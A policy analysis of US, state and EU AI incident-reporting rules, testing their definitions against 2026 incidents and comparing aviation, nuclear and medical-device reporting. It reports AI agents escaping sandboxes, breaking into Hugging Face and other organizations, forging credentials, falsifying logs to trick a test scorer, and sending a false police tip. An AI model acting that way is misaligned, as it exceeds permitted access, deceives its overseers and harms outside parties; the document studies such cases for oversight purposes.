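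In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warned that sweeping requirements can produce information that isn't very useful. He preferred to focus on critical incidents involving "very specific capabilities". Moran's bill names the capabilities but leaves Commerce to define them precisely. In the same article, Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, suggested requiring reports of deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and weapons threats, and making reports of near misses voluntary.

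### What officials could do with the reports

Commerce would have to inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs within 48 hours of receiving a report of an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm. The developer would first have up to seven days to report to Commerce, although the bill tells Commerce to require faster reports of such dangers. The 30-day deadline for less urgent reports refers to the paragraph on supplemental reports, probably because of a drafting error. Read literally, the bill therefore sets no deadline for telling Congress about an ordinary first report.

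In return, the bill would generally bar anyone from using a report as evidence against the developer that filed it, and bar any government from using the information to regulate that developer or take enforcement action against it. But agencies could use a report to enforce the reporting duty, and to respond to, mitigate or prevent a risk to national security or public safety. The bill doesn't make clear when preventing a risk would count as regulating the developer. Prosecutors could also build a case from facts they found independently. Overall, these terms favor learning from incidents over holding developers accountable. Failing to report could cost up to $2 million, and each day of a continuing violation would be a separate offense.

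LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) lists the bill as H.R. 9477 and shows its referral to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce on June 25. Other AI bills were also waiting. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that none of the 11 bills that committees approved over the summer had reached the House floor by September 17.

### Rival bills

In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a simpler list. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses California's four kinds of incident but drops the injury requirement for stolen weights and loss of control. The LessWrong commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that three of the four then require no harm. Developers would have 72 hours to report to the Commerce Department, down from 15 days in an earlier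 draft.

This would cover the stolen weights and probably the night with the broken pump. It would also again require the trivial report about an engineer with an expired permission. "Loss of control" would still be undefined, which matters more when an incident can be reportable without an injury. A dangerous capability would not be reportable as an incident.

Moran and Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, also introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes a duty to report covered incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The duty applies only to systems offered to third parties and excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". Moran's two bills therefore treat tests very differently. If a model escaped from a test and attacked a real company,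 his own bill would probably require a report, but the Kill Switch Act might not.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three larger proposals that had drawn attention by December 4: a revised FRONTIER Act from Trahan, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a bipartisan discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would give a new regulator in the Commerce Department the power to oversee evaluations of advanced models and to block dangerous models. Bills that Congress doesn't pass by January 3, 2027 lapse. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects the incoming Democratic majorities to press for safety legislation but considers its scope and timing uncertain under divided government.

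### The White House and the agencies

The executive branch has moved faster than Congress but has not created a clear legal duty. On October 4, President Trump created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, using his administration's term for AI. Days later, after Anthropic disclosed that a model in testing had filed visa applications on a real government website, the task force announced that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models (Hoefer 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*).

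The task force called this a national security duty rather than a voluntary step, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*. The article adds that the report it relays names no sanctions and no way to monitor compliance. A task force can't create an enforceable duty just by announcing one. Jay Clayton, who leads the task force, told CNBC that the Federal Trade Commission or the Justice Department would handle wrongdoing, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*, but those agencies could act only if the developer had broken an existing law.

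At its first meeting, on October 15, the task force put Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, in charge of reporting. He is to develop ways for companies to give the government "early warnings and systemized notifications" of "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues", according to a White House summary quoted by CNA. Early warnings could cover capabilities that haven't yet led to an incident. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. But two days later, Clayton cited the visa applications as a reason it was considering mandatory reporting. The task force has 120 days to make recommendations, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026), which means they are due in early February 2027. On November 12, Michael described progress on national reporting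 standards, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*.

The most carefully drafted federal definition is in a voluntary document. On October 16, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. Their central term is "control incident", which National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes as an incident in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits or oversight its operator imposed. Hoefer notes that such an incident counts whether or not it affects anyone outside the developer.

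The agencies use "near miss" for an earlier stage than Wei and Heim do. The night with the broken pump would be a full control incident under the agencies' definition, because the agent had already defeated the operator's control. A near miss would be an event that only created a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. For example, an agent might find a working password to the controller just before a technician shuts it down. Anyone comparing counts of near misses under different rules will need to know which definition each rule uses.

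The definition excludes actions that an attacker directed. If a criminal hid an instruction in a web page and the agent followed it and poisoned the water, this would not primarily be a control incident, even if forty people were hospitalized. The contractor's theft of weights isn't one either, because a person did it.

Under the practices, developers should first make any reports the law requires, and may then share control incidents and near misses with NIST and the NSA. Moran's bill would restrict the use of developers' reports in court, but the practices do not address legal privilege, according to National Law Review. The publication also expects courts and insurers to treat the practices as a benchmark for reasonable conduct, so ignoring them may later count against a developer.

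### How a federal rule could displace state thresholds

Congress can preempt, or override, state laws. Moran's bill has no express preemption clause, so developers would report to Commerce under the federal list and to the states under theirs. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast. The word "new" might spare California's existing duty but stop the state from lowering its threshold later. State officials could still benefit, because the federal definition is broader than California's and a state attorney general could opt in to receive the reports and sue for penalties.

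Support for overriding stronger state laws has since weakened in Congress. Broadband Breakfast reports that Trahan's November outline would preempt only weaker state laws, creating a "federal floor", and that Lieu would reject a bill that made federal standards a ceiling. None of the three December proposals preempts stronger state laws, according to Hashim and colleagues. Anthropic has circulated a draft that would preempt stronger state laws. The draft borrows language from California and would override some state laws on incident reporting, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

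California can also choose to let developers follow a federal standard instead of SB 53's, if Cal OES designates one that is equivalent or stricter. The FRONTIER Act would be the easiest to designate, since it covers nearly everything on California's list and has a shorter deadline. Moran's list is broader, but Commerce might exclude some models that California covers.

Cal OES may designate guidance documents as well as laws, so it could consider the agencies' October practices. Designating them would make voluntary federal advice binding on any developer that opted for it. The practices are a poor match, though, because they make reporting control incidents optional and don't count a contractor's theft of weights as one.

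### SB 53 as the national standard

The case for copying SB 53 into federal law is mostly practical. Three states already share its definition, developers have begun building procedures around it, and an injury is easier to establish than a dangerous capability. Congress might also find it easier to pass a short list that the industry already knows.

ARI opposes the idea partly because federal laws are hard to change. California passes hundreds of bills a year and can correct a definition that works badly, but Congress can take years to amend a law even when everyone agrees it should. ARI therefore wants any federal law to let an agency adjust which incidents developers must report. Moran's bill does this by allowing Commerce to add to the list. The FRONTIER Act as introduced lets Commerce raise the thresholds for computing power and company size, so that the law covers fewer models and developers,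 but doesn't expressly let it change the definition of an incident. ARI also objects that SB 53 doesn't require a company to reduce a catastrophic risk it has found, and wants federal experts to have legal authority to respond.

Uniformity is a good reason to have one federal definition, but it doesn't favor the one in California's SB 53 over a broader one. The harm from a narrow definition would depend on whether Congress also barred states from requiring more. If Congress adopted SB 53's wording as a minimum, New York's new office could still try to use its rulemaking power to require reports of stolen weights. If Congress preempted broader state requirements, no state could require a report of such a theft until someone had died or been injured.

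## Testing the definitions on the incidents of 2026

Real incidents are a good test of a reporting definition because nobody arranged their details to suit an argument. An analyst should first write down the facts and the date the developer learned each one, and only then read the statute. The analyst should then check each clause element by element and note any element that is not met. It also helps to change one fact and see whether the answer changes.

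The incidents that became public in 2026 are a skewed sample. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* mentions dozens more that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has documented across all the major AI companies. Cases tend to become public because they affected an outsider or the company chose to publish them, so failures that stay inside a company are probably underrepresented.

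### The breach of Hugging Face

The July breach followed two months of failures to keep AI agents isolated. In May and June, OpenAI was training several research models in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. It intended most of the agents to have no contact with the internet or with one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the failures. On May 12, an agent left a note for other agents in internal software they all used. On May 26, an agent reached the internet. By June 26, agents had administrator access to the shared software, and on July 4 their activity crashed it. Security staff opened an incident the next day and rebuilt the software, which incidentally erased the agents' messages. OpenAI then resumed its tests.

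The tests measured hacking ability. OpenAI (2026) explained on July 21 that, to see the most the models could do, it had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. The main test, ExploitGym, had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents stuck on these 198 tasks began to look for help elsewhere.

By July 8, the agents were back on the internet and exchanging messages again. On July 10, one of them found login credentials that someone had left exposed online for Hugging Face accounts. Over the next two days, agents used the credentials and previously unknown software flaws to run their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. They obtained a limited amount of private data and many more credentials. Hugging Face counted 17,600 hacking actions between July 9 and July 13, according to a Politico article quoted in the California State Assembly's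 *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026). The agents then turned back to OpenAI's network, and by July 19 they had administrator access to one of its research clusters.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, described an attack that an autonomous AI system had carried out from start to finish. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on July 19, eleven days after its agents had regained internet access. OpenAI realized on July 20 that it was responsible and told the public on July 21. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the sequence from a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. According to Willison, OpenAI learned that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done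 so.

Independent investigators have examined only part of this. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe a total of six days' work at OpenAI's premises by two employees of the nonprofit METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, also a nonprofit. In a summary of the report, Greenblatt (2026) says that about 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 joined the attack. The unreleased model accounted for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol for roughly 5%.

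OpenAI supplied about 1,300 agent transcripts, and nearly all the data came from July 7 to July 13. The agreement let the investigators study how the agents behaved, reasoned and collaborated. It excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the intrusion and the quality of the company's own investigation. The investigators' remit also didn't cover what OpenAI's staff knew in May and June or what they did about it. The investigators took no payment and didn't see OpenAI's report before it came out.

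### Three clauses that need a victim

Nobody was hurt, which rules out SB 53's clause on model weights, whatever files the agents could reach inside OpenAI's research network.

The clause on loss of control does not cover the breach for the same reason, although the breach otherwise fits it well. The agents acted outside their limits for days before OpenAI noticed. John Lindsay, who works on security at OpenAI, was more cautious about the term at a legislative hearing on August 10. According to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), he said that loss of control has technical and legal meanings, and that the factors OpenAI considers include whether a model is pursuing the objective it was given and whether people could contain it. OpenAI could therefore argue that it did not lose control because its agents never stopped working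 on the test. That is a weak defense of a break-in nobody asked for, but California would need to answer it if the injury requirement were removed.

The clause on catastrophic harm comes a little closer to applying. An autonomous cyberattack is the kind of conduct it covers, but the damage was far below 50 casualties or $1 billion. Under the broader reading, a smaller harm might be enough if the risk was that large. The best argument that it was that large is that many developers build on models and software from Hugging Face, so an intruder who tampered with them could do damage far beyond one company. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets.

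That leaves only deception. If the intrusion had also knocked out software that a clinic relied on, and a patient had been hurt as a result, the injury requirement would have been met. OpenAI would then probably have had to report the loss of control, even though the agents' conduct would have been the same.

### What Cal OES said

Jonathan Snow, the deputy director for homeland security at Cal OES, testified at the same hearing. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan asked him whether the office's reporting portal had received any reports, and he didn't give a number. He said the office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on the incidents, but that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold". He also acknowledged that the incidents had become public through voluntary disclosure rather than a legal duty to report.

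Snow's answer settles less than it seems to, because he didn't say which threshold he meant and presented the point as something Bauer-Kahan had already mentioned. She had misstated the clause on loss of control, saying it applied only if the loss of control could reasonably be foreseen to lead to 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. That clause requires only one injury. The background paper for the hearing described the reporting duty in terms of death, bodily injury and damage above $1 billion. It left out the deception clause, and neither Snow nor Bauer-Kahan mentioned deception in their exchange.

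OpenAI and the outside investigators published their reports on August 26, sixteen days after Snow testified. The investigators' report contained the best public evidence of deception. But if the breach was reportable, OpenAI's 15-day deadline for reporting it had passed around August 4.

A Cal OES spokesperson later told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is correct, but this was an unusual cybersecurity incident. Snow himself had told legislators that these cases were different because there was no attacker, since no human had directed the intrusions. A law about the behavior of frontier models is more relevant when a company's models attack others than when hackers attack the company.

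Snow said the office was still evaluating the thresholds and would work with the Legislature if they needed to change. Bauer-Kahan thought the companies' voluntary disclosures were probably more useful to the state than the reports SB 53 would have produced. She may well be right about these incidents, but the state had no power to require those disclosures.

### Did the agents deceive OpenAI?

The investigators found that agents had tried to make their cheating look legitimate. According to Greenblatt's summary, agents altered some activity logs, and more than 7% of the transcripts contained records an agent had deliberately falsified. The falsifications were easy to notice and seem to have been tests of the method. The investigators saw no agent succeed in changing the original records behind the transcripts.

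The agents' deception was usually aimed at a program. They wrongly believed that the test's automatic scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating, and their most common reason for joining the attack on Hugging Face was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it or tamper with it. Greenblatt writes that they "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans".

OpenAI could rely on that finding, because SB 53 covers deception against the developer that subverts its controls or monitoring, and a scorer only marks answers. A regulator could reply that a developer watches its agents mostly through software. Lindsay told the hearing that OpenAI and its advisers were going through billions of agent actions, which is more than any staff could read by hand. If fooling the developer's software counts as fooling the developer, much of the attack on Hugging Face was preparation for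 deception.

The regulator would also have an argument that doesn't depend on the scorer. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents forged administrator credentials for one of its internal systems on July 13. Most people would consider forging a credential a deceptive technique, and it succeeded against a control.

There is less evidence on whether the agents subverted OpenAI's monitoring. Eleven days passed before the alert, which could have been because the agents concealed their activity or because the monitoring was weak. The investigators couldn't determine which, because the agreed scope didn't cover how well the safeguards worked.

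### Does the evaluation exclusion apply?

California's AI law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running only from its deception clause. The other three clauses would apply to a test that injured someone. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* therefore overstated the exclusion when it reported that the law "expressly excludes" such evaluations.

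Even within the deception clause, the exclusion covers only an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior", which on the narrower reading means deceiving the developer. In ExploitGym, models try to exploit flaws in software assigned to them. Nobody designed it to test whether a model would falsify its records or forge credentials for OpenAI's systems, and nobody asked the models to attack another company.

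OpenAI could argue for a broader reading. Its July 21 statement says the evaluation prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation through complex attack paths, with the usual filters off. Hiding one's tracks and using false credentials are ordinary parts of hacking, so a realistic hacking test would likely bring them out. The narrower reading could also discourage good tests, because developers who gave their models more freedom would have to report more often. But the same argument would exempt almost anything a model did during a hacking test, including an attack on a stranger's computers.

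Some of the conduct began in training, outside any evaluation, so the exclusion can't cover it. The agents had been passing messages during training since May, and OpenAI found that the more severe kinds of unauthorized communication increased over one training run. But an unauthorized message isn't necessarily deceptive, and OpenAI says these exchanges often began when an agent left a note for its own later use.

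The clause also requires the deception to demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", and wrote that highly capable agents can now get around technical controls and take dangerous actions that no human directed. It would be awkward for the company to tell California that the same events demonstrated no increase in risk. It would probably answer that the warning concerned models without proper safeguards. The filters were off, OpenAI never intended to release the main model and has since deactivated it, and Lindsay told legislators that the conditions weren't representative of normal deployment.

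Neither a court nor the Attorney General appears to have ruled on any of this. Mission Local reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation. Lindsay told the committees that he couldn't yet classify the incident in legal terms and offered to follow up once OpenAI had finished its own inquiry.

### SB 1047 and the warnings in May

Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047, which he also wrote, would have covered the incident because several kinds of event could trigger its reporting duty. He is probably right, since at least two of those events occurred. The agents did something no user had requested, and OpenAI's technical controls failed critically. The breach also added to the risk rather than only revealing it, because OpenAI's agents held working credentials to another company's systems for several days.

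SB 1047 would have required a report by July 23, 72 hours after OpenAI made the connection on July 20. Newspapers had covered the breach by then, so for the breach itself, the main benefit of the requirement would have been a guarantee that the state heard about it.

A lower threshold could have made much more difference earlier. An internal team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled the July 5 incident didn't understand what those messages meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. Under Representative Moran's bill, an agent's attempt to gain unauthorized access must be reported within seven days, so a report would have been due in early June, about five weeks before the breach. The first version of the RAISE Act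 might not have required one, because a single agent's unauthorized internet access is weak evidence of a risk of 100 casualties, and a developer could reasonably have waited for more.

It is hard to say how much an early report would have achieved. Someone on the team would have had to recognize that the event was reportable and tell the staff who file reports, and OpenAI evidently had trouble passing on this kind of information. A legal duty to report would at least have given the company a reason to fix that. It is also unclear whether an official who read the report in June would have asked for the tests to stop.

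### Anthropic's three breaches

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Kyla Guru, a policy manager at Anthropic, told the August hearing that the company had reviewed about 141,000 test logs and found three cases in which a model had broken into a real organization. The outside partner running the tests had left an internet connection open, although Anthropic had told the model in its instructions that it had none. The real organizations had names very similar to those of the invented targets. The models used basic techniques, and Guru said the break-ins affected no customer data. Anthropic halted the tests, notified the organizations, and published the cases on July 30.

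SB 53 didn't require a report. There was no injury, and nothing in Guru's account suggests the models deceived Anthropic, so the dispute about the evaluation exclusion isn't relevant here. She also said one of the models wasn't a frontier model. If it was trained with less computing power than the statute specifies, the law wouldn't have covered that case even if someone had died.

The original RAISE Act is harder to apply here than to the Hugging Face breach. The models mostly followed their instructions, but against the wrong target. The open connection could count as a critical failure of controls. The three break-ins used basic methods, and whether they are evidence of a risk of mass casualties depends on what the organizations do and how far the models could have gone.

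Suppose one of the invented targets had been a hospital with nearly the same name as a real one, and a patient had been hurt when the model got into the real hospital's systems. This would meet SB 53's injury requirement, but Anthropic could still argue that it hadn't lost control of the model, because the model was following its instructions. SB 53 doesn't define loss of control, so the argument would have a fair chance of succeeding.

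Moran's bill avoids that question because it lists unauthorized access directly. But Anthropic could invoke the bill's evaluation exclusion. Guru said the safeguards on Anthropic's released models would have blocked the break-ins, so the behavior may not indicate what a deployed model would do. The partner's mistake with the internet connection weakens this argument, because the exclusion applies only if the test was the sole cause.

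### Meta's incident and the German wiki

Snow said that AI systems from Meta, as well as OpenAI and Anthropic, had entered real businesses' production systems during training or internal testing. According to Mission Local, Meta publicized its incident itself. On those facts, the analysis is much the same as for Anthropic's breaches. Snow described no injury, so SB 53 wouldn't apply unless the system had also deceived Meta. Whether the incident would meet the broader definitions depends on details such as how the system got in and whether Meta had told it to attack anything.

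OpenAI hadn't publicly disclosed that its agents took over the German wiki in May. Mission Local credits Reuters with linking the episode to the company. Passing messages through the wiki might have helped the agents avoid OpenAI's monitoring, but there is no sign that they chose it for that purpose, so the deception clause probably doesn't apply. Moran's list covers the case more easily, since the agents took over a site they had no permission to control.

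Without Reuters' reporting, the public might not know about the wiki. KQED similarly noted in July that companies' silence doesn't show that nothing happened. GovAI's list of the ways recent incidents had reached the public by September includes independent research, government evaluators, the companies that agents had breached, and the AI firms themselves, but not mandatory reports.

### Visa forms and a false police tip

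In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model had filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the US State Department between May and August. According to Hoefer, the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form, but when the copy failed to load, it found the real form on a live website and submitted it there. The department processed none of the applications and said its systems were never compromised. Anthropic itself told the government about the episode.

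No American state law would have required a report. Even under the first RAISE Act, incomplete visa forms are poor evidence of a risk of 100 casualties. The answer under Moran's bill is less clear. The model went beyond the practice environment it had been given, but it didn't break into anything, because anyone can open the State Department's website. The federal agencies' voluntary definition of a "control incident" fits better, and Hoefer thinks the visa applications look a lot like one.

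Another of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected the tip in late September and told the police in early October. This case may have come closest to injuring someone, because a false tip about a crime can send armed officers to an innocent person's door. Yet it is the hardest to fit into any of the definitions, because the model deceived the police rather than its developer and doesn't appear to have broken into anything.

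The police complained that the tip took roughly two months to detect and report. California's deadline wouldn't have shortened that delay much. If an officer had injured someone in July and the law had applied, Anthropic's 15 days would have started only when it discovered the incident in late September, so a report in early October would have been on time.

### The cases compared

The table applies each text as though it had been in force when each incident occurred. SB 53 and the final RAISE Act share a column because they define a critical safety incident the same way. The European column also reflects the Code of Practice, which may cover more than the four harms in the AI Act.

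| Case | SB 53 and final RAISE Act | RAISE Act as first passed | EU serious incident | Moran's bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | Arguable: no injury, but agents falsified records and forged credentials | Yes: an unrequested attack, failed controls and strong evidence of increased risk | Arguable: a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code, but lawyers dispute the research exemption | Yes: unauthorized access, which had also occurred in training |
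| Anthropic's three breaches | No: no injury and no sign that the models deceived Anthropic | Arguable: controls failed, but the techniques were basic | Arguable: the Code may cover the break-ins, but none of the four harms is obvious | Arguable: unauthorized access, but Anthropic could invoke the evaluation exclusion |
| Meta's test incident | No: no known injury or deception of Meta | Arguable: depends on how much danger the access revealed | Arguable: the Code may cover it if the breach was serious | Arguable: unauthorized access, but the evaluation exclusion might apply |
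| German wiki | No: no injury, and no clear intent to deceive OpenAI | Arguable: unrequested, but thin evidence of a risk of mass harm | Arguable: a breach with little concrete consequence | Yes: agents took over a site without permission |
| Visa forms | No: no injury and no deception of Anthropic | No: poor evidence of a risk of mass harm | No: none of the four harms, and no cybersecurity breach | Arguable: the model left its practice environment, but the website was public |
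| False police tip | No: no known injury, and the model deceived the police rather than Anthropic | No: poor evidence of a risk of mass harm | No: none of the four harms appears to have occurred | No: not on the list, unless the model also exceeded its permitted access |

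## Thresholds in aviation, nuclear power, medicine and cybersecurity

Regulators of aircraft, reactors and medical devices set reporting thresholds long before AI legislators did. Wei and Heim reviewed nine industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They found that near-miss systems tend to be voluntary, while mandatory reporting generally applies to severe harm, such as deaths and serious injuries, so California's injury requirement looks typical.

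American airlines, nuclear plants and device makers must all report some events that hurt nobody. The best precedents for a harm threshold are newer rules on automated vehicles and cyber incidents, but even those require some reports when nobody is injured.

### Aviation

After an accident, an aircraft's operator must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but doesn't regulate airlines. Under federal regulations, an accident involves a death, a serious injury or substantial damage to the aircraft.

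The operator must also give immediate notice of certain "serious incidents". The Code of Federal Regulations (2023) lists a failed flight control system, a crew member too ill to work, a fire in flight, and engine debris that escapes other than through the exhaust. FindLaw's *§ 49.830.5 Immediate notification* also includes a near miss, in which an airliner's encounter on a runway requires "immediate corrective action to avoid a collision". These are all observable events, so the operator doesn't have to estimate how close anyone came to dying.

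Reporting requirements are lighter for harmless incidents. eCFR's *§ 830.15 Reports and statements to be filed* requires a written report within 10 days of an accident, but requires one after a listed incident only if the authorities ask for it.

The NTSB added six kinds of incident to the list in 2010. According to Holland & Knight's *NTSB Amends Reporting Requirements* (2010), the agency included escaping engine debris because investigators had lost critical evidence when they were told late about engine failures. Airlines already had to report such failures to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the industry's regulator, but investigators still sometimes reached the engine too late. As an indication of their workload, the NTSB adopted 1,436 investigative reports across all kinds of transport in 2025, according to its *2025 Annual Report to Congress*.

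For everything less serious, the United States has the voluntary Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). NASA runs it and removes identifying details from reports, and with certain exceptions the FAA can't use the reports to punish anyone. Wei and Heim put the total at more than two million reports since 1975, roughly 40,000 a year. They say the system has revealed hazards that no other source had shown.

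American aviation has a short list of events that must be reported to investigators and almost no threshold for voluntary reports. The voluntary system is hard to copy. The Federal Railroad Administration set up a similar one, also run by NASA, but only 23 of 800 railroad companies joined, and some of those left because they thought it was ineffective.

### Denmark's protected duty to report

Denmark made near-miss reporting compulsory and protected the people who report, after its authorities had learned that people withhold reports without protection. In 1997, the country's freedom of information law forced the aviation authority to reveal the contents of its reports, and by 1998 the number of reports had fallen to half the 1996 figure, according to slides from the Civil Aviation Administration, Denmark (2007). *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark*, drawing on an article by Peter Majgård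 Nørbjerg, explains that air traffic controllers also feared sanctions and so did not report aircraft that came too close together.

Denmark's parliament changed the law unanimously in 2001. *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper Denmark presented to ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, describes the new system. The system covers any irregularity that "has or may have influenced flight safety" but has not resulted in an aircraft accident or incident. Failing to report is illegal, but prosecutors can't use a report against the person who filed it, and officials who disclose one break the law.

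Reports about flight operations rose by more than 75% after the change. In 2002 the authority received 3,617 reports of all kinds, in a country with around 1,700 registered aircraft. About 870 of the reports (24%) concerned air traffic control, and the authority says many of these were of a type nobody had reported before. The reports revealed many situations in which an aircraft or vehicle could have strayed onto a runway in use, and the authority and service providers took action.

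At least part of the 75% rise was probably a recovery from an earlier fall. If flight reports had halved by 1998 and stayed there, a 75% rise would have brought them back to only about 88% of the 1996 level, though the two counts may not cover exactly the same reports. Denmark introduced the duty, the confidentiality and the immunity together, so the numbers don't separate their effects. The new reports from air traffic control are stronger evidence, because they gave the authority information it hadn't been getting.

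A Dutch case suggests that the immunity mattered. In 1998, a Delta Air Lines crew abandoned a takeoff at Schiphol airport because a tug was pulling a Boeing 747 across the runway. Prosecutors charged three controllers, and the court found them partly to blame but didn't punish them. Eurocontrol, Europe's air traffic agency, claimed that the case halved the number of reports, according to the journalist Julian Moxon.

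Denmark's law protects individual pilots and controllers. The American AI laws put the duty to report on companies, which worry about lawsuits and competitors as well as prosecution. The Danish results are therefore better evidence for protecting a developer's engineers than for protecting the developer itself.

### Nuclear power

Operators of American nuclear plants must report many faults that have had no consequences. Federal regulations require them to file an event report within 60 days of discovering, among other things, a condition that "could have prevented the fulfillment of the safety function" of important equipment. A backup pump that wouldn't have started can require a report, even if nobody needed it. For more urgent events, operators must telephone the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) within one, four or eight hours.

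The NRC then works out which reports matter most. Its Accident Sequence Precursor program began in the summer of 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004). The idea came from a review group that had reported the year before the accident.

When an event such as a power cut disrupts the plant, analysts calculate the probability of damage to the reactor core, given what went wrong and which safeguards still worked. The event counts as a precursor if that probability is at least one in a million or a figure specific to the plant, whichever is higher. For a broken part, analysts calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. The fault counts as a precursor if the increase was at least one in a million.

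In a simplified example, a plant loses outside power once every 25 years on average. It then needs one of two diesel generators, each of which fails 1 time in 20. If both fail, the plant relies on a last backup, which fails 1 time in 100. Assuming the failures are independent, the chance of core damage from a power cut in any year is 1/25 × 1/20 × 1/20 × 1/100, or one in a million.

If one generator is broken, the chance of core damage is 1/25 × 1/20 × 1/100, or 20 in a million per year, of which the fault adds 19. A fault that lasts three months adds nearly 5 in a million and is a precursor, while one that mechanics repair within a week adds about 0.4 in a million and isn't. If the power fails while the generator is broken, only one generator and the last backup remain to prevent core damage, so the probability is 1/20 × 1/100, or 1 in 2,000.

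According to *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025), operators filed 165 event reports for 2024. NRC staff screened out 141, analyzed the other 24, and found that nine were precursors. They found a tenth, which the operator hadn't reported, through an inspection. In eight of the ten, a part was broken or unavailable but no accident had begun.

Two events at the Waterford plant in Louisiana show why the calculation is useful. In March 2024, a transformer failed and caught fire, and the reactor shut down automatically. The NRC put the probability of core damage at 6 in a million, below the plant's threshold of 18 in a million, so the fire wasn't a precursor. In October, a diesel generator failed during a routine test, and analysts assigned the fault an exposure time of 94 days. In its preliminary assessment, the NRC counted this fault, which inspectors had to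 find, as a precursor, although there was no fire or emergency.

The program has shown that a few events account for most of the risk. The NRC identified 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, and two of them, both losses of outside power, made up about 65% of the total risk. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* counts 63,005 events and conditions evaluated for 1969 to 2005. Only 262 had a core damage probability above one in a million, and three were above one in ten, including a fire at the Browns Ferry plant. Whether such events predict actual disasters is a separate question, but a raw count of reports would clearly be a poor measure of risk.

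A higher threshold would have hidden nearly all of this. The NRC also reports "abnormal occurrences" to Congress, using much stricter criteria. No event at a commercial nuclear power plant met them in fiscal 2025, according to the NRC (2026). Serious events can be overlooked if they don't trigger immediate notification. An event at a Massachusetts imaging company in fiscal 2024 met the criteria, but the NRC had received no immediate notification, and nobody recognized the event's importance until January 2026.

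### Medical devices

American medical device makers must report a death or serious injury that their device may have caused or contributed to. They must also report a malfunction if the device or a similar one "would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury" if the malfunction happened again. The usual deadline is 30 days after the manufacturer becomes aware of the event.

Under this test, the developer would have to report the night the pump was broken, because the pump normally works and people would probably drink the water if the agent raised the chlorine dose again. The developer would not need to argue about how close the town came to being poisoned. But if the plant also had a reliable automatic shut-off, the developer could argue that a repeat would be unlikely to injure anyone.

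The EU's rule for medical devices is broader because it uses "might", a much lower bar than "likely". It covers incidents that "might have led or might lead" to death, serious deterioration in someone's health or a serious public health threat. Legislators removed the same wording from the AI Act.

The American rule produces many reports. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) says it receives more than two million device reports a year. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 90% of the reports in the FDA's central database come from manufacturers complying with mandatory requirements, so the agency would know far less without those requirements.

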